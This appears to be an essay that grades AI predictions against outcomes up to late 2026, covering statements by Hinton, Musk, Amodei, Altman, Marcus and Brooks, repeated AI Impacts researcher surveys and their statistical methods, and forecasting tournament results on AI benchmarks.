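AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed because the workforce kept growing. That tests adoption, but Hinton's sentence was about capability. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, argues that Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI could do the diagnostic work, but knew less about regulation, insurance and the rest of the job, which also affected whether to stop training radiologists.

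The capability claim was also wrong after five years. Even in 2025, most radiology models detected a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover part of a day's work. A general medical-imaging model from the Chinese company Alibaba appeared in the journal *Science* only in September 2026, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026).

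Even if software had read scans better than people, radiologists would still have had plenty to do. Gans reports that diagnosis takes only about a third of their time. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Caseloads also rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This narrower reading makes the prediction look better but doesn't justify the advice. The physician in *The New Republic* knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

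### Musk's successive dates

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI developer xAI, has warned about the dangers of AI since 2014. He has repeatedly predicted that AI will surpass people within about two years.

| Date of statement | Prediction | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
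| 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything", this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | A few weeks left |
| August 2026 | AI that does "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Open |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes Musk's 2024 and 2026 statements and accuses him of quietly pushing the date back. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each and got no reply. The 2025 statement comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly collection by the blogger jessicata. The blogger grades the 2024 prediction "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

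Moving a date back isn't evasive in itself, and Musk introduced the 2024 prediction as "my guess", so one miss is only moderate evidence against him. But his 2025 forecast, "next year for sure", left almost no probability for 2027 or later. He in effect abandoned it when he gave the end of 2027 for purely digital work, a narrower achievement, and he should have explained to his audience what had changed his mind.

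### Amodei on code and Altman on agents

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He said that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". The six months ended in September 2025, and people still disagree about whose code he meant and how to count it.

Jessicata graded the prediction false "in the relevant sense". Counting every line of code in the world would be uninteresting, because a short script can produce any number of lines. Jessicata expected AI's share of the code that large technology companies put into their products to be below 90%. A reader who looked at the transcript noticed that Amodei was talking about jobs at the time and guessed that he meant economically useful code.

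The anonymous website Intelligibberish complains in *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) that the claim "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" after the deadline. According to one evaluation that jessicata's readers discussed, the claim was false even at Anthropic when measured in lines of code. Nobody in that discussion produced a figure of 90% for September 2025 on any of these readings. Most of the dispute arose because Amodei did not specify which companies he meant or how to count the code.

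Critics also say that Amodei's date for human-level AI keeps slipping, but the forecasts they compare were for different things. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that he gave two to three years in 2023 and again about twenty months later. In 2023 he described a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and by 2025 he was describing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

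The second forecast is Anthropic's official position. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners' intellectual abilities across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The AI safety group Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date. The deadline is now a few months away. One of jessicata's readers warned that the forecast is weaker than it seems, because it covers tasks that prize winners could do in hours, days or weeks, whereas discoveries that win Nobel Prizes take years.

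Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, "may" join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. But the word "may" makes the claim hard to refute, and a handful of agents doing paid work would arguably satisfy "first". If Altman meant a change large enough to show up in employment figures, it didn't happen. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 and had no large effect on employment.

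In September 2026 Altman told an interviewer that a year earlier he had not thought "we would be on a short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but that now it might happen. Marcus finds this hard to reconcile with Altman's claim, thirteen months earlier, that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. The two statements are compatible if superintelligence means ability well beyond PhD level. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Altman has also said AGI will "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

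### Marcus, Schmidt and LeCun

At least one of Marcus's forecasts is easier to check than most of these. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, discussed ten tasks as tests of AI, including some that ordinary people can do and others that only exceptional people can. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Jessicata graded this prediction correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task. A reader thought that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, could probably also write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, which would bring the total to two. In September 2026, Marcus still put the number solved at "approximately zero".

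Marcus did much worse on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said we would likely see "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

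Schmidt's year ended in July 2026, so on these examples his forecast was about two months too early. Suppose "likely" meant 60% and "pure fantasy" meant 1%. A lenient judge who accepts the September result should favour Schmidt by 60 to 1. A strict judge who holds him to July should favour Marcus, but only by about 2.5 to 1. Marcus's dismissal was therefore much riskier than Schmidt's forecast. Even on the strict reading it was only technically right, because a pure fantasy shouldn't happen two months after the deadline.

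Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who long led AI research at Meta, has predicted human-level AI in about a decade. AI Forecast Ledger lists this forecast as pending. It could be proved wrong at any time if such AI arrives early, but nobody can confirm it until most of the decade has passed.

### Brooks's yearly scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, has kept the most systematic record among the sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He predicted that each development would happen by a given year, no earlier than a given year, or not in his lifetime, by which he means not before 2050. He promised to review the predictions every New Year's Day until 2050. He never changes the original wording. When a date arrives, he colour-codes the prediction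 as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and explains why.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that his predictions held up well but that he was "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. For instance, he had expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and he doesn't think any chatbot qualifies yet.

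A forecaster can still grade a prediction generously when its wording is fixed. In 2018 Brooks wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He now says that Waymo, Google's sister company, has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", and that it came "8 years earlier than I predicted". But he doesn't count the prediction as a miss. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the predicted one but rely on human help that the companies don't disclose.

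He has some grounds for this. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked junctions in San Francisco while they waited for remote staff to tell them how to treat dark traffic lights. But Brooks doesn't apply the distinction consistently. He had also predicted that fifty large US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, he agrees to count services with remote operators towards the fifty, then declares the prediction correct eighteen months early because Waymo was in only five cities in 2025 and is unlikely to go beyond ten in 2026. If such services count there, they should count in San Francisco too, and the 2032 prediction was wrong.

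Brooks also credits himself with predicting that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He says this was large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but he explains in the same scorecard that these models are deep-learning networks with many more layers.

A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date is easy to get right, because it is correct even if the event never happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. He can mark this as correct, though the share in 2025 was below 8.5% and he now calls the date wildly optimistic. A fuller grade would also record how far off the event still was when the date arrived.

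His undated warnings are even weaker. In January 2024 he wrote that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). But by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year.

### The State of AI Report's one-year predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is 48% right, or 57% if each partly right prediction counts as half.

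The authors grade their own predictions, but they leave the original wording unchanged and publish a reason for every verdict. The "partial" verdicts deserve the closest look because they leave the most room for generous grading. Of the ten verdicts on the 2025 predictions, five were partial and only two were hits.

Most of the predictions that missed were too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. With half credit for partly correct predictions, the report scored highest on what companies would do, at 75%, and lowest on investment and geopolitics, at 38% each.

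It gives no probabilities, so nobody can work out its calibration. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance and poor if each had an 80% chance. It describes most of its predictions as long shots, but readers can't check this.

### Were company leaders only slightly early?

Todd reviewed the eighteen months to October 2026 and concluded that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. In Todd's view, anyone who assumed that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done "pretty well". Todd also found that researchers and professional forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred.

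Schmidt's mathematics forecast easily fits Todd's rule. But the rule allows up to three times the stated wait, which makes it hard for longer forecasts to fail. Musk's April 2024 prediction, which gave about twenty months, would have until 2029, and Hinton's five-year prediction would have until 2031.

The rule also comes from a short period of unusually fast progress. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none has come true.

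Other collections make company leaders look much worse, largely because of what goes into them:

- AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed, one each from Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Altman. The only hit, an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, came from a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns about AI and doesn't run an AI company.
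- Jessicata found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress, but pointed out that people who expect fast progress are more likely to make striking near-term predictions.
- The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) accepts only predictions that have failed or are still open, so nobody can have a good record in it. It even includes the 1970 magazine quotation that Marvin Minsky denied.

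A fair test would choose the leaders and the period first, then grade every dated statement they made, including the unremarkable ones. None of these three collections does that, so for now Todd's finding is best read as a claim about recent forecasts of what AI can do. It is weak evidence about executives' promises in general.

### Does the commercial motive explain the errors?

An early date can attract investors, customers and staff. If company leaders bias their forecasts for financial gain, they should tend to predict things too soon. Marcus says that Musk's errors invariably favour Tesla's share price. The missed predictions by Musk, Amodei and Altman all gave dates that were too early.

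Sincere optimism would produce the same pattern, because people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to start or join an AI company. If the leaders were mainly advertising, forecasters with nothing to sell should have been more accurate, but according to Todd they were further off over those eighteen months. But leaders see their companies' models before the public does, and that knowledge may have outweighed any exaggeration.

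Sceptics have interests too. Brooks runs a company that makes warehouse robots, and in the post where he criticises Waymo's use of remote operators, he mentions that his own robots need none. Marcus writes a newsletter mainly about AI hype. If these interests biased their forecasts, we would expect them to underestimate progress. Marcus's view of Schmidt's forecast and Brooks's date for driverless taxis both fit that pattern. But Brooks says he was too optimistic overall, which this bias wouldn't explain.

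The motive is therefore a good reason to check leaders' forecasts against other evidence, but not to assume that the truth lies far in the other direction.

### Why predictions about jobs have aged differently

People who expected little change in employment have so far looked right, even though Marcus came to look wrong about mathematics over the same period. Todd finds that AI had no large effect on jobs or GDP by October 2026, as most forecasters had expected. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a period that runs until 2030. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei has since put more weight on the possibility that AI will transform and expand some kinds of work.

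Measured by revenue, adoption has been fast. Superforecasters, people selected for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that figure by July. So businesses and consumers can spend heavily on AI well before employment figures change.

Herpfer says the delay occurred because a job combines several tasks. If AI takes over one or two, a doctor spends more time on the others, and the job disappears only when AI can do them all. Gans compares radiologists to canaries in a coal mine because their work seemed unusually exposed to AI. On this view, their survival should make us more confident that other jobs are safe.

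That inference is weaker than it looks, because Medicare and Medicaid's payment rule protects radiologists, while most office workers have no such protection. Changes for beginners can also go unnoticed if we look only at the number of people employed. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suggests that AI may be taking over the routine work on which newcomers used to learn, even in occupations that are short of staff. Herpfer expects most jobs to be reasonably safe only as long as AI falls short of AGI.

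## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Hinton, Musk and Brooks chose to publish their predictions, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues disagreed and kept quiet. A survey starts from a list of people, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, so readers know whom the organisers asked and how many replied. Repeating the questions a few years later shows whether opinion in the field has changed. The organisers can also ask about dozens of smaller achievements, and check those predictions long before anyone can check the ones about human-level AI.

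### Early polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the figures from his graph: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. The paper labels these as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people. If so, 40% of those who answered expected it to take more than fifty years, close to the 42% that other accounts give. On either reading, answers of fifty years or more outnumbered answers of twenty or less by 44 to 18.

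The shorter forecasts had all failed by 1992, and the fifty-year forecast's date passed in 2022. Only the most popular answer, more than fifty years, can still be right.

The poll doesn't fit the usual story of uniform early hype. AI Impacts' collection of public statements contains only six from before 1980, all predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon, and Michie reached about eleven times as many people. But he asked when the mood was changing, and a poll in 1960 might have had quite different results. Müller and Bostrom describe 1972 and 1973 as turning years, when Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* and the British government received the critical Lighthill report on AI research.

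The results of later polls varied widely depending on who was invited. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 123 participants voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than the "every task" definition in later surveys. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The conference-goers had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% for the hundred most-cited AI researchers. The most-cited researchers gave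 a median date of 2050, ten years later than the conference-goers.

### The AI Impacts series

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run the same survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The first two surveys covered two conferences, and the last two covered six publication venues.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
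|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. In the question, respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continued without major disruption.

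The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider range of venues doesn't seem to explain the jump, because researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved far less, from 2029 to 2027.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not release the results until September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* announced them.

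The 15% of researchers who responded may differ from the 85% who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the team offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague, and that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end.

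The team measured one bias in the opposite direction. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply expected HLMI eleven years sooner than other respondents. If they had replied at the average rate, the forecast date would have been slightly earlier. These checks can't detect differences of opinion between people who replied and people who didn't if those differences are unrelated to gender, seniority or where people studied.

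### Tasks, occupations and the wording of the question

In 2023 the team asked 1,714 respondents about HLMI and another 774 about full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two forecast dates were 69 years apart. They ought to be close, because it is hard to see which occupation could be left over if machines can do every task. The team had assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different sorts of people.

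Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about occupations and tasks differ, but they offer several guesses. Respondents reach the occupations question after answering questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after naming a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may make them more cautious. Some may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have estimated when employers would replace everyone, despite being instructed not to.

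When respondents named a job that would be among the last, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes their own.

A second difference in wording had a smaller effect, but still a large one. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The team had seen the same pattern in earlier surveys and doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

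In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the first two surveys, Scott Alexander suspects that many respondents had no settled opinion to report. A researcher who works on computer vision or robot arms may never have considered when machines will do everything, and so may make up an answer on the spot. Small changes in wording can then change that answer a lot.

This is a good reason to distrust 2047 as a date, but a weaker reason to distrust the move from 2060 to 2047. Both surveys used the same wording, so any bias it introduces should affect both figures. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents expected a wait of 34 years, which is shorter than the 37 years in the 2022 survey overall.

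### From individual answers to one curve

Nobody in the survey draws a full forecast. Each person supplies three points, for instance a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers among those who gave years. The analysts turn the three points into a curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and puts the chance that the event has happened within t years at

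F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. A computer picks the k and θ that make the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible. Two numbers can't usually match three points exactly, so the fit distorts some answers.

The analysts then average all the curves at each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

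Averaging the years gives a misleading result because some respondents answered "never", which Grace and colleagues record as 100 million years. The mean wait for an even chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

Averaging probabilities has a milder problem of the same kind. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by some year at 90%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 40%, although two of the three think it quite unlikely. A few confident people pull the mean up for early dates, and a few doubters pull it down for late ones. Adamczewski therefore uses the median curve. He also replaces the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast.

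| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His code puts the occupations date at 2110, six years earlier than the published figure.)

Adamczewski's 50% date, 2073, is 26 years later than the 2047 date for tasks, which he found was reported far more widely than the date for occupations. Most of the difference comes from including the occupation answers and using the median, and little comes from the better-fitting curves. He says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. Both dates are defensible summaries of the same answers, so 2073 doesn't correct an error in 2047, and a newspaper could report either as what experts think.

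The experts also disagree widely, which neither date shows. For the chance of full automation by 2048, Adamczewski's curves for the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%. Few of the experts seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace's team asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

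### How the milestones turned out

The HLMI dates are still decades away, but the surveys also cover specific tasks, 32 of which have stayed the same since 2016 apart from small edits. In 2023, Alexander graded these tasks against the median date from each of the first two surveys. The table lists the nine tasks he counts as achieved in both gradings.

| Task | Achieved | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey |
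|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | mid-2020 | 2025 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than those in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | mid-2026 |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
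| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

Four of the nine came earlier than the 2016 respondents had predicted, two came in the predicted year, and three were late by a year or less. Alexander counted six tasks that the respondents had placed too late and six too early on the full list, which includes tasks AI had not achieved by the predicted date. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly certain that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, but it had not.

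The 2022 respondents did much worse, although they had six more years of evidence. AI did all nine tasks before their median dates, and did eight of them so early that the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of it happening by then. AI had already done three of the tasks when the survey went out. An AI called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected that level of play in 2027.

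Some respondents may have found it strange to see an achieved task on a list of future ones, and assumed that the question meant something harder. But this can't explain why the median forecasts were between four and ten years for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed.

Alexander calls the grading hard and subjective, and his own tables are inconsistent about two more tasks, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video. A missed date is also less informative than an early success, because the survey defines a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Perhaps no such laboratory was interested in Angry Birds. AI companies may have been able to do some of the tasks that look late but never tried, so the 2016 respondents may have underestimated the pace of progress more than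 the even score suggests.

The 2022 respondents also poorly predicted the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual orders. The respondents expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't done so when he wrote.

### The forecast for famous mathematical problems

In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems fit for a top journal in 2066. By 2022 those dates were 2027 and 2037. These were two of the largest changes in the series, both in the right direction.

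The 2023 survey added a harder task, solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The pooled answer was 27 years, or about 2050. In December 2024, according to Todd, the median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate. If the two figures are comparable, the estimate had become less accurate between 2023 and 2024.

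The 2024 respondents' median forecast of 29 years implies about a 4% chance that the task would be achieved within the first 21 months, assuming the same chance each year. A forecaster who had said 20% would have given the actual outcome five times the probability. The respondents' miss was serious but not extreme, and it should be discounted somewhat because people picked out this task afterwards for being so far off. If several dozen tasks each had a 4% chance of being achieved within 21 months, we should expect one or two to be achieved by then.

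Other experts, on a panel that regularly makes forecasts about AI, were less surprised. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

### Learning or lag

The same kind of expert did well in 2016 and badly in 2022. Alexander suggests that respondents may choose a wait that sounds suitable for a task's difficulty instead of predicting a date. They would then give a hard but manageable task the same number of years whenever they were asked. If AI achieved that task in 2023, their answer would look far-sighted in the 2016 survey but foolish in the 2022 one.

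His tables contain some evidence for this. In 2022, half of the 32 median dates were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten years away. People who had estimated a date for each task separately would be unlikely to have produced so many round numbers.

But the typical wait did get shorter. In 2016, 15 of the 32 dates were exactly ten years away, which made 2026 the most common answer. Six years later, the most common answer was 2027. Across all the tasks, the median date slipped by three years, halfway between the zero expected if respondents kept to their original dates and the six expected if they gave the same wait each time.

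The surveys show what the field believed in 2016 and in 2022, and its membership had largely changed in between. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 survey had also taken part in 2016, so the surveys can't show whether any individual learned from a mistake.

Respondents' expectations for HLMI shifted somewhat between 2016 and 2022, even though the forecast date only moved from 2061 to 2060. If they had believed in a constant yearly chance of HLMI and seen no relevant news, the six years that passed without it should have moved the date to 2067. The 2060 date means that they had seen some progress and allowed for it. The larger change came only after ChatGPT had made the progress obvious to the public. If researchers had special insight into where their field was heading, we would expect them to have made that change before the public did, but they hadn't made it by the summer of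 2022.

A rough calculation suggests that the thirteen-year shift was about right for the evidence at the time. By Alexander's grading, AI had not yet achieved 29 of the 32 tasks when the 2022 survey went out. If each of those tasks had a constant yearly chance of being achieved that matched its median date, AI should have achieved about 3.5 of them in the first year. It achieved six, or 1.7 times as many. Dividing the 37-year wait for HLMI by 1.7 gives about 22 years, which puts the date at 2044, close to the 2047 that respondents gave in 2023.

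One argument for a smaller shift is that ChatGPT accounted for five of the six successes, so those five were closer to one surprise than to five. Another is that HLMI has to include physical work, and an AI's ability to write good essays is poor evidence about when one could wire a house, which the 2023 respondents thought was 17 years away. An argument for a larger shift is that most of the 2022 respondents had given the early successes a lower probability than the constant-rate assumption does, so they should have been more surprised than the calculation implies.

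Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed less consistently than their date for HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for the other 11, with an average change of only one year. Because the tasks were expected sooner than HLMI, that change isn't so different in proportion from the thirteen-year change for HLMI. But researchers pushed back those 11 dates during one of the fastest years of progress in the field's history, and they seem to have done the same for famous mathematical problems a year later. They had accepted that AI in general was progressing faster, but they didn't apply this to every task.

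The latest answers in the series are from December 2024, before the mathematical results of 2026, so no one yet knows how far those results would move the respondents' date for HLMI.

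## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and bets

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, whereas AI Impacts paid its respondents for taking part, whether or not their answers were right. Tournament organisers fix the questions and criteria beforehand, include some deadlines only a few years away, and score the answers when those dates pass. People who bet on a forecast do much the same with a single question, and some also announce how they will change their minds if they lose. These records are short, but readers don't have to guess what probability a forecaster had in mind.

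### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to answer 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts on one of these subjects. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants discussed the questions in four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

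By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, including four about how well AI would do on hard tests. MATH has problems from contests for the best American high-school students, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

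| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score. The experts gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if no AI had won gold, their score would have been only 0.007 worse than the superforecasters'.

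The evidence in the experts' favour is probably closer to 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the two averages, than to the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the ratios for all four questions. Multiplying assumes the questions were independent, but all four depended on the progress of the same few language models.

Across the 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but both groups expected faster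 change in their own field than the superforecasters did. Part of the AI experts' advantage may therefore have come from a general optimism about their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

### Why simple rules did better

Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, none of which happened, or about quantities that change slowly.

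The scoring makes this hard to avoid. A careful forecaster who gives an unlikely event a 5% chance scores 0.0025 when it doesn't happen, while the no-change rule scores a perfect 0. The rule does badly only when such an event happens, and none may happen in three years. The rule can't have done well on the AI benchmarks, where performance rose a great deal.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than individual skill did. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

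The institute had also hoped to learn whose views about human extinction deserve more trust. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so the result doesn't support either the most worried or the least worried forecasters. This isn't very surprising, since few of the questions were about AI and people could do well on many of them by expecting little to happen. An estimate of extinction risk also depends on things that no question due by 2025 could test, such as whether people can control AI far more capable than themselves.

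More questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Both groups expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expected one to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader of her article found that the experts had started with much higher figures, then lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. If the actual cost in 2030 is as high as Cotra expected, the discussion will have made the experts less accurate.

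### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Superforecasters had already underestimated progress on two of these benchmarks a year before the tournament. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best scores in June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra published her article, the superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it rose to 68%. On MATH, where the best model had scored about 7%, they predicted about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

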